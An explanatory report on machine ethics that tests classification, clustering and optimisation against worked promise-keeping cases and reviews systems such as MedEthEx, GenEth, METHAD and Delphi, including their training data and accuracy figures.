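# Machine-learning methods for moral judgement: what classification, pattern recognition, clustering and optimisation can and cannot capture

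## The proposal and the parts of moral reasoning

Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines judge or act in morally acceptable ways. In *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006), Allen, Wallach and Smit presented it as an attempt to build moral decision-making into computers and robots themselves, unlike computer ethics, which studies what people do with computers. They put aside whether a machine could ever be a full moral agent, with a mind and free will, and saw the engineering problem as getting machines to act as if they were moral agents. In *Machine Ethics or AI Alignment?* (2025), Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe researchers in the neighbouring field of AI alignment as looking for ways to make AI behave as people intend, while researchers in machine ethics draw mostly on moral philosophy.

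Some researchers in machine ethics propose handling moral problems with standard machine-learning tools. Programs already filter e-mail, recognise faces, group customers and plan routes. These researchers suggest that a program could similarly sort acts into permitted and forbidden, recognise moral patterns, group similar cases or people, or pick the act with the highest moral score. How well this can work depends on how much of a moral judgement can be represented as data and computed.

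### Programming principles and learning from examples

*Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) divided systems into top-down, bottom-up and hybrid, and the field still uses this division. A top-down system starts from a moral theory or a set of rules, which programmers translate into code. A bottom-up system learns how to judge or act from examples or experience. A hybrid system combines the two approaches.

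Jeremy, an early program, is a simple example of the top-down approach. According to *Computational Machine Ethics* (Zhong, Song and colleagues, 2025), the user enters the available actions, the people each action would affect, and a rough estimate of how much pleasure or displeasure each person would feel and how likely that is. Jeremy then returns the action with the greatest net pleasure, without learning from any examples of right and wrong. By contrast, a neural network that Guarini built in 2006 learned from cases of killing and letting die, each with a verdict on whether the act was acceptable, and then classified further cases.

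Writing rules by hand and learning from examples both have problems. A programmer who writes the rule "do not break promises" has to add an exception for cases where breaking one would save a life, and soon that exception needs an exception of its own. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) point out in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* that a strict rule becomes extremely long if it has to include every such amendment. Learning from examples looks attractive because people can often judge a case without being able to state the rule behind their judgement. But the data must be labelled consistently and describe the right properties of each case. Even then, Tolmeijer and colleagues warn, the machine may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those it learned from.

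### Four cases about a promise

The exceptions in that rule come from an example that Jackson, Pettit and Smith use in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, in an argument about whether moral verdicts follow a pattern. Someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and judges the act right. Finally, the person learns that many more people died as a result, and judges it wrong again.

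To apply a learning method to the story, we have to represent it as features, which are properties of a case expressed as numbers or categories. Three features are enough here. P is 1 if the act breaks a promise and 0 if it does not, S is the number of lives the act saves, and L is the number of lives lost because of it.

| Case | What happens | (P, S, L) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The agent keeps the promise | (0, 0, 0) | Permissible |
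| B | The agent breaks the promise for nothing | (1, 0, 0) | Wrong |
| C | The agent breaks the promise to save a life | (1, 1, 0) | Permissible |
| D | The agent breaks the promise to save one life, at the cost of five | (1, 1, 5) | Wrong |

This coding adapts Jackson, Pettit and Smith's example to compare the methods, and they are not responsible for the changes. It adds case A and changes "many more" deaths to five. The original has one act and one person who keeps learning more about it, whereas the table has four acts with all the facts given from the start. The coding also omits details that might matter, such as who received the promise and whether the agent could have foreseen the five deaths.

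### The four techniques

Classification means using labelled cases to learn a rule that assigns verdicts to new cases. A label is a verdict attached to a case in the data, usually by human annotators. A spam filter, for example, learns from e-mails that users have marked as spam or not spam. The program searches a family of possible rules, such as weighted sums of word counts, for one that matches as many of the users' marks as possible, then uses that rule to mark new messages. In moral classification, the cases are rows such as (1, 1, 0), the labels are "wrong" and "permissible", and the rule has to assign verdicts to unlabelled rows such as (1, 3, 1).

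Pattern recognition is a looser term. Here it means learning an internal representation in which cases that call for the same treatment lie close together. A phone that gathers all the photographs of one person into an album does something like this. The software is trained on photographs with some indication of which ones show the same face. It learns to turn each photograph into a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a position in a space with many dimensions. Training moves pictures of the same face closer together and pictures of different faces further apart. The software then gives each new photograph a position, which determines its distance from all the others. A classifier can work on these positions instead of the raw pictures, so one system often uses both techniques. The distinction is still useful because a system could correctly place similar cases together and attach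 the wrong verdict to them.

Clustering groups cases or people by similarity, without being given verdicts or predefined groups. A supermarket might cluster its customers using purchase records, a measure of how alike two customers are and, in many methods, the number of groups wanted. One common procedure assigns every customer to the nearest of several group centres, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. The resulting groups have no names, so someone still has to look at a group and decide that it consists of, say, families with small children.

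Optimisation means choosing the option that scores highest on a stated measure, with or without constraints. A route planner uses a road map and travel times to compare possible routes on a measure such as minutes to arrival, then returns the best one. A driver who refuses toll roads adds a constraint, which removes some routes before the comparison begins. In symbols, the planner picks the option *a* from the set *A* of allowed options for which the score *u*(*a*) is largest. A moral optimiser needs both a moral *u* and a set of options. It can't be applied to Case C until someone adds what else the agent could have done, which was presumably to keep the promise and let the person die.

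Training a classifier is optimisation in a second sense, because the program adjusts its rule to make its errors on the labels small. This does not seem enough to justify calling present-day AI utilitarian by design, as Vishwanath and Slavkovik suggest one could. Utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, but a classifier in training minimises its disagreement with the annotators, who may believe strictly in promise-keeping and care little about total well-being.

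### What researchers have built

Researchers have used some of these techniques much more than others. Tolmeijer and colleagues collected 49 papers describing 48 systems and found that most were top-down, with logical reasoning the most frequent technology. Just under a quarter mixed top-down and bottom-up elements. Only five, about a tenth, relied on learning alone. Three of these used neural networks and two used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the rewards and punishments that follow its actions. Six more systems, including Jeremy, used optimisation alone. Over half of the papers evaluated their system only informally or not at all, so these counts are weak evidence of which techniques work.

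Zhong and colleagues surveyed the field again five years later, aiming for a representative picture rather than a complete one. Their table of decision methods lists 25 works under logic and five under utility calculation, compared with four under supervised learning (learning from labelled data) and six under reinforcement learning. The method tends to vary with the moral source. About 70 per cent of the work that starts from rules or consequences is top-down, and about 80 per cent of the work that starts from datasets or examples is bottom-up.

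Such counts probably understate the role of machine learning. Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) note in *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* that reviews of work before 2020 tended to leave out reinforcement-learning agents, because studies of them have become common only in the last few years. Counting papers also gives Delphi, a language system trained on a very large collection of people's moral judgements, the same weight as a prototype with a single lifeboat scenario.

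Neither survey has a heading for clustering, partly because both set out to collect machines that judge or act. Zhong and colleagues exclude studies that only analyse how people make moral choices, where grouping people by their judgements is more likely to appear. The Moral Machine experiment is one example. Its online platform gathered over 40 million decisions about unavoidable accidents with autonomous cars, and the researchers used information about participants' backgrounds to look for patterns of preference among groups and regions. Pattern recognition has no heading either. It is part of the neural networks and, in an older form, of case-based reasoning, which finds earlier cases similar to a new one and transfers their conclusions.

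### Six parts of moral reasoning

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003), which the philosopher Henry Richardson revised in 2018, treats moral reasoning as responsible thinking directed at deciding what one ought to do, and organises the subject around seven questions. This report draws six activities from those questions and assesses how well the techniques capture them: noticing the relevant features, weighing them, reaching a verdict, applying judgement to new cases, giving reasons to others, and revising one's own judgements and aims. The list omits two of Richardson's topics, the link between reasoning and motivation and whether good reasoning has to use principles.

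Noticing which facts matter is an easily overlooked part of moral reasoning. Richardson borrows a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, whose student in occupied Paris had to choose between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French. The student gave weight to his mother's need and to the fight against the occupation, but none to the prospect of wearing a uniform, although that was also a fact about his situation. In cases A to D, whoever chose P, S and L did all of this noticing before any method started.

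Weighing deals with conflicting considerations. W. D. Ross held that a promise gives one a duty to keep it, and that a duty to prevent a serious accident can override that duty. A consideration that counts for or against an act but can still be outweighed is called a contributory, or *pro tanto*, reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* describes its subject as, among other things, how morally relevant factors interact to determine what is permissible. The interaction matters because, if every factor always contributed the same amount, one could infer its weight from a single pair of cases and use it everywhere. Shelly Kagan called this kind of reasoning the additive fallacy. Ross seems to have been undecided. He denied that any general rules settle which of two duties is more stringent, but he also wrote of the "greatest balance" of rightness, which sounds like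 a sum. Richardson doubts that talk of strength explains much in Ross's example, since calling the duty to save a life the stronger one may only restate the conclusion that one ought to save it.

A verdict is the final judgement on a case, such as "wrong" or "permissible", and for a person who is deliberating it leads to an intention to act. Reasoning sometimes fails to reach a verdict, but a classifier with two labels will still return one of them. Sartre's student, for example, arguably ought to have done each of two things but could not do both, and neither duty overrode the other.

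People usually apply moral judgement to new cases by analogy. For example, a contract for surrogate motherhood can be compared to an agreement with a babysitter, which nearly everyone accepts, or to an agreement with a prostitute, which many people do not. Which comparison is closer depends on whether payment for child care or payment for the intimate use of a body is the more relevant feature, so the reasoner has to return to noticing and weighing features. Richardson concedes that philosophers have little useful to say about how to decide between competing analogies.

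Giving reasons matters because people have to settle many moral questions together, and on Richardson's account they do so best as independent agents who work out an answer between them. He thinks people may take others' moral testimony into account, but he doubts that anyone can properly surrender their judgement to a group's verdict. But people asked to defend a moral intuition often find nothing to say, and the order in which scenarios appear can sway even professional philosophers. The six activities are therefore a standard for good reasoning, and if a machine falls short of it, many people may too.

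Revision can change a person's principles and aims as well as correct their factual mistakes. John Rawls described a process, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about cases to each other until they cohere, with neither automatically taking priority. Someone who holds that promises always bind might give up the principle after thinking about case C, or keep it and change their mind about the case. Richardson adds that people can revise the set of considerations they recognise and, following John Dewey, that they can rethink their ultimate aims. In terms of the table, a person can decide that it needs another column, or that it was designed to answer the wrong question.

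### What people judge and what is right

The verdicts in the table can be read as what certain people judge about the four cases, which is a matter for descriptive ethics, or as what is in fact permissible or wrong, which is a matter for normative ethics. A system that returns the listed verdict in all four cases has predicted the judgements of whoever supplied the labels. Whether that means it has found out what is right is disputed.

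The gap causes less trouble with pictures of animals, as Tolmeijer and colleagues explain, because there is a fact about whether a photograph shows a giraffe. Researchers testing moral systems have to choose a standard, usually public opinion, the opinions of ethics experts, or the law. Members of the public disagree with each other, as do the experts, and the law doesn't cover most everyday questions, including most lies. The gap would remain even if people agreed. People in large parts of the world broadly accepted slavery until about 150 years ago, and a classifier trained on their labels could have scored perfectly by calling it permissible.

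## Classification from a few stated features

A very simple classifier can already handle the four promise cases. It gives each feature a fixed weight and adds up the results:

score = b + wP·P + wS·S + wL·L

An act is permissible if its score is above zero and wrong otherwise. The constant b is the score of an act with none of the three features. With b = 1, wP = −2, wS = 3 and wL = −3, case A scores 1 and case B scores 1 − 2 = −1. Case C scores 1 − 2 + 3 = 2, and case D, with its five deaths, scores 2 − 15 = −13. These scores give the right verdict in all four cases.

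### How training finds the weights

Such weights are easy to find by hand, but a program can also find them from the labels. One of the oldest training methods, the perceptron rule, starts with every weight at zero and goes through the labelled cases one by one, classifying each with the current weights. If the program classifies a case correctly, it changes nothing. If it classifies a permissible act as wrong, it adds that case's feature values to the weights and adds 1 to b. If it classifies a wrong act as permissible, it subtracts the same amounts. On cases A to D, in that order, the program makes seven corrections and then gets through a full pass without an error. It ends with b = 1, wP = −1, wS = 1 and wL = −5. Newer methods usually make smaller adjustments, but they also use the labels to set the weights.

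The weights look a lot like contributory reasons. A weight's sign shows whether a feature counts for or against an act, and its size shows how much. In case C the broken promise still counts against the act, but the life saved outweighs it.

Although both sets of weights fit all four cases, they disagree about the row (1, 3, 1), where the agent breaks a promise and saves three people but causes one death. The weights chosen by hand give it 1 − 2 + 9 − 3 = 5, which classifies the act as permissible. The trained weights give it 1 − 1 + 3 − 5 = −2, which classifies it as wrong. Philosophers have argued for decades about sacrificing one person to save several, and the four labels don't settle the question. The trained weights classify the act as wrong largely because case D happens to involve five deaths, so a single correction moved wL by five.

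### A feature that counts both ways

Some patterns of verdicts defeat every choice of weights. Add a feature W, which is 1 if the promise was to commit a wrong, such as helping with a burglary. Keeping an ordinary promise is permissible and so is breaking a wrongful one, while the other two combinations are wrong. (No lives are at stake, so S and L are zero.)

| Act | (P, W) | Verdict | What the weights must satisfy |
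|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps an ordinary promise | (0, 0) | Permissible | b > 0 |
| Breaks an ordinary promise | (1, 0) | Wrong | b + wP ≤ 0 |
| Keeps a wrongful promise | (0, 1) | Wrong | b + wW ≤ 0 |
| Breaks a wrongful promise | (1, 1) | Permissible | b + wP + wW > 0 |

Adding the two conditions for permissible acts gives 2b + wP + wW > 0, but adding the two for wrong acts gives 2b + wP + wW ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights satisfy all four conditions. More examples or longer training would not help, and the perceptron rule would never stop making corrections.

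The usual fix is to add an interaction term, an extra feature made by multiplying two others. P × W is 1 only when the agent breaks a wrongful promise. With b = 1, wP = −2, wW = −2 and wPW = 4, the four scores are 1, −1, −1 and 1, as required. Breaking a promise now lowers the score by 2 if the promise was ordinary and raises it by 2 if it was wrongful.

This behaviour fits holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count against an act in one case and for it, or not at all, in another. Philosophers dispute holism, but a classifier can represent this behaviour whether or not holism is true. It doesn't even need the interaction term if the acts are described by different features. If the features are "breaks a binding promise" and "commits the promised wrong", each with a weight of −2, and b stays at 1, a plain sum gets all four cases right. So whether a moral pattern is additive depends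 partly on the choice of features.

Holism increases the amount a classifier has to learn. With 20 yes/no features, a plain weighted sum has 21 numbers to learn, counting b. Allowing an interaction between every pair of features raises this to 211. If any combination of features might matter in its own way, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) combinations to learn, and a label for one gives no information about the others. A working system therefore has to assume that most combinations need no special treatment. Neural networks such as Guarini's can form their own combinations of features, but they also depend on some assumption like this.

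### From weights to clauses

The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson encountered the limits of weighted sums in a medical setting. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers when a competent adult patient has refused a recommended treatment. The worker can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist grades both options on the duties to prevent harm, improve the patient's life and respect the patient's autonomy. Four cases served as training data. Each number below is the right option's grade on one duty minus the other option's grade on the same duty.

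| The patient refuses | Right option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A life-saving antibiotic, for religious reasons | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| Relief from the symptoms of a virus, because of false rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, in the belief that the cancer has gone | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Simple surgery on a disfiguring growth, out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

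Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights are not expressive enough for such duties, and their own table proves it. A weighted sum would have to give every row a total above zero. Adding the antibiotic row to twice the chemotherapy row cancels harm and benefit and leaves −1 for autonomy, so the weight on autonomy must be negative. But adding twice the virus row to the surgery row also cancels harm and benefit and leaves 2 for autonomy, so the same weight must be positive.

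The team therefore used inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (2020) points out that this method does not need huge amounts of training data. The same paper recommends logics in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, because moral rules have exceptions. In the original promise story, a new fact cancels an earlier conclusion in this way.

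From the four examples, MedEthEx learned a principle that also covered the other 14 cases possible under its grading scheme. Under this principle, the worker should try again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or give up a large benefit.

### GenEth, step by step

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a more general tool that builds the list in conversation with an ethicist. One example is whether a car's automatic control should take over from a driver who is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something.

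The ethicist enters a case, says which of the two actions is better, and names the features that make it so. Each feature gets a whole number for how far it is present or absent in each action, and GenEth infers a duty to increase or reduce that feature. In one published case, the driver is speeding to get a passenger to hospital. The relevant duties are to respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. Leaving the driver in control gets (1, −1, 1) on these duties, in that order, and taking over gets (−1, 1, −1). The ethicist prefers leaving the driver in control, so GenEth subtracts the second set of grades from the first and stores the result, (2, −2, 2), as a positive example. It also stores the result with its signs reversed, (−2, 2, −2), as a negative example.

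Learning starts from a principle so permissive that every action counts as preferable to every other. GenEth then raises the minimum difference it demands on each duty until no negative example passes. If this shuts out a positive example, the program adds an alternative clause to let it back in. It stops when all the positive examples pass and none of the negative ones do. Six driving cases produced a principle with five clauses. One action is preferable to another if it does at least one point better on any of these:

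- staying in lane
- preventing a collision
- preventing imminent harm
- keeping to the speed limit, provided it is no more than one point worse at preventing imminent harm

The remaining clause accepts an action that is no more than one point worse on lane-keeping, autonomy, speed and imminent harm.

In the hospital case, leaving the driver in control is two points better at preventing harm, which is enough to prefer it. Taking over is two points better on speed, but it fails the proviso because it is also two points worse at preventing harm. When a driver is far above the limit for no good reason, taking over would not harm a passenger, so under the speed clause the car should take over.

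This format has advantages over a list of weights. GenEth can explain a choice by showing the clause behind it and the cases that led to that clause. It also detects contradictions. If two cases have identical grades but opposite verdicts, and both verdicts are correct, the ethicist has to add a feature or use a finer scale. The program therefore gives some help with noticing what matters, but a person still has to supply the missing feature.

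To handle wrongful promises, the ethicist has to choose suitable duties before GenEth starts learning. GenEth stores only the differences between two actions, and W (that the promise was to do something wrong) is equally true of keeping the promise and breaking it, so subtraction removes it. The ethicist would have to replace W with something that differs between the two acts, such as a duty not to commit the promised wrong. That duty could then outweigh the duty to keep promises without any feature changing direction. Anderson and Anderson think moral principles can be written in this form without higher-order relationships between features. A holist could reply that the ethicist has already taken the context into account when choosing the duties and grades.

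The learned principle can also be too permissive. Suppose a driver swerves out of the lane to avoid a cyclist, and the automatic control would steer the car back. Taking over satisfies one clause of the principle because it is better for staying in lane, while leaving the driver alone satisfies another because it is better for preventing imminent harm. Each action counts as preferable to the other, so GenEth ranks them equally, even though taking over would steer the car at the cyclist. Anderson and Anderson describe verdicts on untested cases as provisional and expect further cases to refine the principle. Someone could repair this fault by entering the case, but would first have to think of it.

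In an evaluation of GenEth, five ethicists answered 28 questions from four domains and agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers, or about 88 per cent. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, who agreed every time. The other four agreed in 95 of 112 answers, about 85 per cent, and none of the program's verdicts had a majority against it. But around 60 per cent of the questions came from the training cases, so the program was repeating verdicts it had been given. Agreement on those questions shows that ethicists agree with each other, but it is little evidence of how well the principle extends to new cases.

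Hooker and Kim (2018) raise a different objection in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*. They imagine a company that has an innocent manager sent to prison because this would benefit ten thousand other people. They argue that if each beneficiary adds one point, the Andersons' system can rule this out only by scoring the violation of the manager's autonomy at −10,001, whereas −2 would be enough if there were one beneficiary. Yet the wrong done to the manager does not seem to depend on how many people benefit.

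This is a good objection to weighted sums, because in the promise example enough lives saved will outweigh any fixed penalty for a death. The objection is weaker against clauses, which don't add anything up. MedEthEx has a clause that accepts the patient's refusal whenever the difference in autonomy is at least 3, regardless of the other two numbers, and a similar clause could protect the manager. Hooker and Kim also object to using ethicists' intuitions as the data, and replacing weighted sums with clauses doesn't solve that problem. They would derive rules by testing whether an agent could consistently will that everyone with the same reasons act in the same way.

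### METHAD and its 69 cases

Each of the Andersons' principles covers one type of dilemma. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) tried to cover many types with a single system, METHAD, which advises on whether a medical treatment should go ahead. The user enters twenty facts about the case, including the likely effects on the length and quality of the patient's life, the patient's capacity to decide, and any instructions written in advance. METHAD passes these values through a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network of nodes linked by 54 weighted connections. Some of the nodes stand for moral principles, such as autonomy. Each node adds up its weighted inputs and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a number between 0 and 1. The network repeats this until the values settle, and the output runs from 0 (strongly against the treatment)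 to 1 (strongly in favour).

Meier and colleagues trained the weights with a genetic algorithm. It starts with random sets of weights and, over many generations, keeps those whose outputs come closest to the labels, combines them and makes occasional random changes. The data were 69 cases from published collections. The team rejected court rulings because what is legal is not always ethical, and surveys of the public because they can't reflect the detail of clinical cases. Many of the books suggested a solution, which became the label. For the other cases, the institute's ethicists entered the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. METHAD is therefore trained to reproduce labels that are, in some cases, predictions of what a committee would decide.

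The system agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of the cases it was trained on and 75 per cent of new cases. Among the new cases, agreement was 92 per cent where patients had refused treatment but only 60 per cent where the treatment was futile. It was 27 per cent for mental health, a category with just three cases. All these figures count an output as agreeing with its label if both fall on the same side of 0.5. An output of 0.45 against a label of 0.6 is therefore an error, while 0.55 against a label of 1 is agreement.

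GenEth's 88 per cent and METHAD's 75 per cent do not show that GenEth is the better judge, because the tests differed. METHAD's figure comes from unseen cases of seven kinds, while GenEth's mixes old and new questions about four narrow dilemmas. Both figures are little evidence of how the systems would judge controversial cases. The Andersons looked for cases on which ethicists agree, and IEAI's *METHAD*, the project page of the Munich institute that funded the work, describes test cases with a commonly understood answer.

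One of METHAD's early errors, more informative than the averages, occurred when competent patients refused a highly beneficial treatment, as Jehovah's Witnesses do when they refuse blood transfusions. Its recommendation to treat them anyway was 0.3 to 0.6 too high. In many training cases, a large gain in life with few side effects had gone together with treatment, and METHAD had not learned that a refusal can override this. Meier and colleagues reduced the error by adding variations in which autonomy was decisive. The antibiotic case in MedEthEx has the same structure, but a reader can find the clause in MedEthEx that protects a fully autonomous refusal, whereas METHAD's protection is spread across its weights. The team found the fault because they already knew what the answer should be.

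### Features that are missing or already moral

Suppose an agent makes a promise at gunpoint and later breaks it, which is permissible. The row for this case is (1, 0, 0), the same as for case B, where breaking the promise is wrong. No rule that uses only P, S and L can get both cases right, however many interaction terms it has. Extra verdict classes do not help. An "abstain" option does not help either, because the program would have to abstain on every broken promise with this row, including the easy cases. The only solution is to add a feature for coercion, and someone has to realise that it is needed.

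In a medical example from Meier and colleagues, METHAD without an input for loss of quality of life would learn to recommend any treatment that added enough time and had the patient's consent, even if the patient spent the extra year in excruciating pain. They deliberately left out justice, the fourth principle in the theory they used, because theories of fair distribution conflict and health systems follow different ones. The user therefore has to decide whether a treatment costs too much. GenEth would detect the problem with the extorted promise, but only after someone had entered both cases.

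*Do androids dream of being good people?* (2023) objects more generally that the first commandment of ethics should be "thou shalt not treat a person as ...". On this view, a patient or a student is a unique being and more than an instance of a case. But GenEth assumes that if one act is right and another wrong, they must differ in some morally relevant way, and that assumption is hard to give up. If it holds, a long enough description would include the difference. The objection is more convincing as a warning that no practical list of features will be long enough for every case. METHAD's twenty inputs probably do not cover every case.

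Other features are on the list but already contain a moral judgement. W is one of them, because the interaction term classifies wrongful promises correctly only if someone has already decided that the promised act is wrong. *Do androids dream of being good people?* describes a robot in a war that has to distinguish an innocent child, used as a human shield, from a decoy made to look like one. Before it can apply any rule about harming people, the robot would need what the essay calls an "ethical dignity test" for beings worthy of respect. Sensors cannot measure innocence, and decoys can imitate the size, heat and movement that sensors can measure.

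More basic features solve part of this. MedEthEx breaks "fully autonomous" down into sufficient understanding, freedom from outside pressure and freedom from internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. A doctor can check whether a patient understands the diagnosis more easily than whether the patient is autonomous. But deciding that a fear is irrational still involves a value judgement. Training a second classifier to recognise irrational fears would still require people to make that judgement when they label the examples.

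How much this matters depends on who supplies the features. MedEthEx and METHAD are advisory systems, so a person can enter the judgement and the system can work out what follows from it. A robot acting alone would have to make the judgement itself. Two doctors who grade the same patient's capacity differently may get different advice from an advisory system, which cannot determine which grade is right.

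### Cases that do not fit two verdicts

A classifier with the labels "permissible" and "wrong" can describe a situation with no permissible option if it judges each act separately. Suppose the agent can save a person only by breaking a promise and causing someone else's death. Saving the person has the row (1, 1, 1) and, with the weights chosen by hand, scores −1. The alternative is to keep the promise and let the first person die. If that death counts towards L, the row is (0, 0, 1) and the score is −2, so the classifier labels both acts "wrong".

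But the agent still has to act, and two verdicts of "wrong" don't help it choose. The scores favour the first act, though training with two labels doesn't ensure that they rank wrong acts sensibly. GenEth can rank two acts but can't determine whether the better one is still wrong. A system could report both a verdict on each act and a comparison between them. An extra class such as "wrong, but the least bad option" would do much the same, provided that the program receives all the options together, since an act is the least bad only in relation to the others. Neither change would show whether the situation is a genuine dilemma or the weights are mistaken. That would require labels from people who believe that genuine dilemmas exist, whereas Anderson and colleagues designed their system in the hope that a good theory would determine how to act in any dilemma.

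The label "permissible" is also too broad. It applies to drinking a cup of tea, to pulling a child out of a pond, which most people think is required, and to running into a burning building to save a stranger, which many consider beyond duty. Separating these cases requires both more classes and better features. P, S and L leave out how much the agent risks or sacrifices, which often distinguishes a required rescue from a heroic one.

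Dividing a single score into more bands would probably not be enough, because a rescue becomes less of a duty and more admirable as it becomes more dangerous. A classifier can handle this by computing a separate score for each class and choosing the highest. A system that only ranks acts has more trouble. MedEthEx, for example, presents the preferable action as the correct one, and a similar program for rescues would present heroic rescues as obligatory unless the ethicist included a duty that accounted for the rescuer's sacrifice.

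### Declining to judge

Sometimes the right response to a case is to suspend judgement, at least for a while. Anderson and Anderson say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree. A machine that gives advice can follow this policy by passing such cases to its user. A METHAD output near 0.5 is a weaker warning, which suggests that the case needs a closer look.

The simplest "abstain" option works in the same way: it gives no answer when the score is close to the cut-off. But the score is a poor measure of doubt. If the promise classifier abstained whenever its score was between −1.5 and 1.5, it would abstain on cases A and B, the two easiest. It would still classify (1, 3, 1), which has a score of 5, although the training data leave that case completely open.

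A better method is to train several classifiers that all fit the labels, and to give no answer when they disagree. The two sets of weights from the start of the example agree on A to D but disagree on (1, 3, 1), so this method would classify the first four cases and give no answer on the new one. Meier and colleagues trained ten versions of METHAD on each split of their data and averaged the results, and those versions could be used for this check.

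Disagreement between classifiers shows where the data are thin, which may not be where people disagree. If ethicists are almost evenly split on a type of case and the data record only the majority verdict, every classifier may learn that verdict and none will abstain. A system could learn where ethicists tend to disagree if the data recorded each ethicist's label.

Even a well-placed abstention has consequences. Hooker and Kim point out that machines may face situations in which they have to choose, and that not choosing is itself a choice. A hospital adviser that declines to judge leaves the decision with a doctor, who may have time to consult colleagues. In the driving example, a system that can't decide whether to take control leaves the driver in control, which is one of the two actions it was choosing between.

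## Classification trained on crowds' judgements: the Delphi system

GenEth and METHAD need a person to choose the features and enter a value for each one, whereas a language model can take a case as an ordinary phrase, such as "breaking a promise to save a life". The best-known moral classifier of this kind is Delphi, which researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington presented in *Delphi* (2021). They put a demo online, and the public sent it more than four million queries in nine months. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest account of the system. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025) is the team's shorter version, with new experiments.

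### From a phrase to a verdict

Delphi starts from T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. T5 turns one piece of text into another. It splits the input into words and parts of words, turns each into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers. Each layer changes a word's numbers based on the words around it, so "killing" ends up with different numbers in "killing time" and "killing a bear". From the final lists, the model computes the probability of each possible next word of the output. The numbers in these lists replace P, S and L, but nobody chose them, and a person usually can't tell what any one of them stands for.

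An earlier project had trained T5 further on questions about everyday common sense, producing a model called UNICORN. Moral judgements often depend on such knowledge. For example, judging whether it is wrong to tell a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing what would happen. However, Delphi was only 0.2 points more accurate at classifying acts when built on UNICORN than when built directly on T5.

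The last stage, fine-tuning, continues the training on data for one particular task. Each training item pairs a description *s* with a human answer *j*. The program adjusts the parameters to make *j* more probable given *s*, which amounts to minimising the sum of −log *p*(*j* | *s*) over all items. Fine-tuning Delphi took about three days.

Delphi accepts either an act or a statement as input. For an act, it returns a class (good, bad, or "discretionary", meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". For a statement such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others", it returns agreement or disagreement and a phrase such as "yes, it is kind". The phrase makes the verdict more specific but doesn't give a reason for it.

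Free text removes one obstacle from the previous section. "Breaking a promise made at gunpoint" and "breaking a promise for nothing" had the same row, (1, 0, 0), but they are different phrases, so a language model can learn to treat them differently, as long as whoever describes the case mentions the gun.

### The Commonsense Norm Bank

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, combine five existing datasets.

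| Source | Items | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1,449,134 | Rules of thumb about everyday situations |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories with a moral and an immoral action |
| Scruples | 28,296 | Pairs of acts to compare |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 28,242 | Social media posts, marked for offensiveness |
| ETHICS | 20,948 | Short, clear-cut scenarios |

The total is about 1.7 million items, but people made fewer separate judgements than that. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend". A program turned each rule into about five items on average by rephrasing it as a question, adding the situation it came from, or replacing "okay" with "wrong" and reversing the answer.

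ETHICS has separate parts for justice, duties, virtue, utilitarianism and commonsense morality. The commonsense part contains 13,910 training and 3,885 test scenarios, according to *Decomposed Trust* (2025). Of these, Delphi was trained only on the short ones, which are one or two sentences long. ETHICS omits divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment by design, so these scenarios include few hard cases.

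Many of the situations come from Reddit, including a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel, and others from an advice column. The Norm Bank therefore has plenty of material on flatmates, weddings and phone calls. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it has too little on trade-offs between large costs and benefits, which would include case D. Crowdworkers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, supplied the judgements. Where the source datasets recorded who these workers were, most were white and American.

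### How well Delphi predicts the crowd

Delphi's main reported result is 92.8 per cent accuracy on items it had not seen in training. Three crowdworkers rated whether each of Delphi's phrases was plausible, and the team took the majority view. The raters accepted 91.2 per cent of the phrases about acts and 94.3 per cent of those about statements, and 92.8 is the average. Asking raters whether an answer is plausible is a weaker test than checking whether they would give the same answer independently.

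With three classes (good, discretionary and bad), Delphi matched the original labels 80.4 per cent of the time. When Jiang and colleagues merged "good" and "discretionary", the figure rose to 93.5 per cent. About two-thirds of Delphi's errors on acts were therefore confusions between good acts and optional ones. A two-class system loses this distinction because it labels both kinds of act "permissible", but Delphi often misses it even with a class for each.

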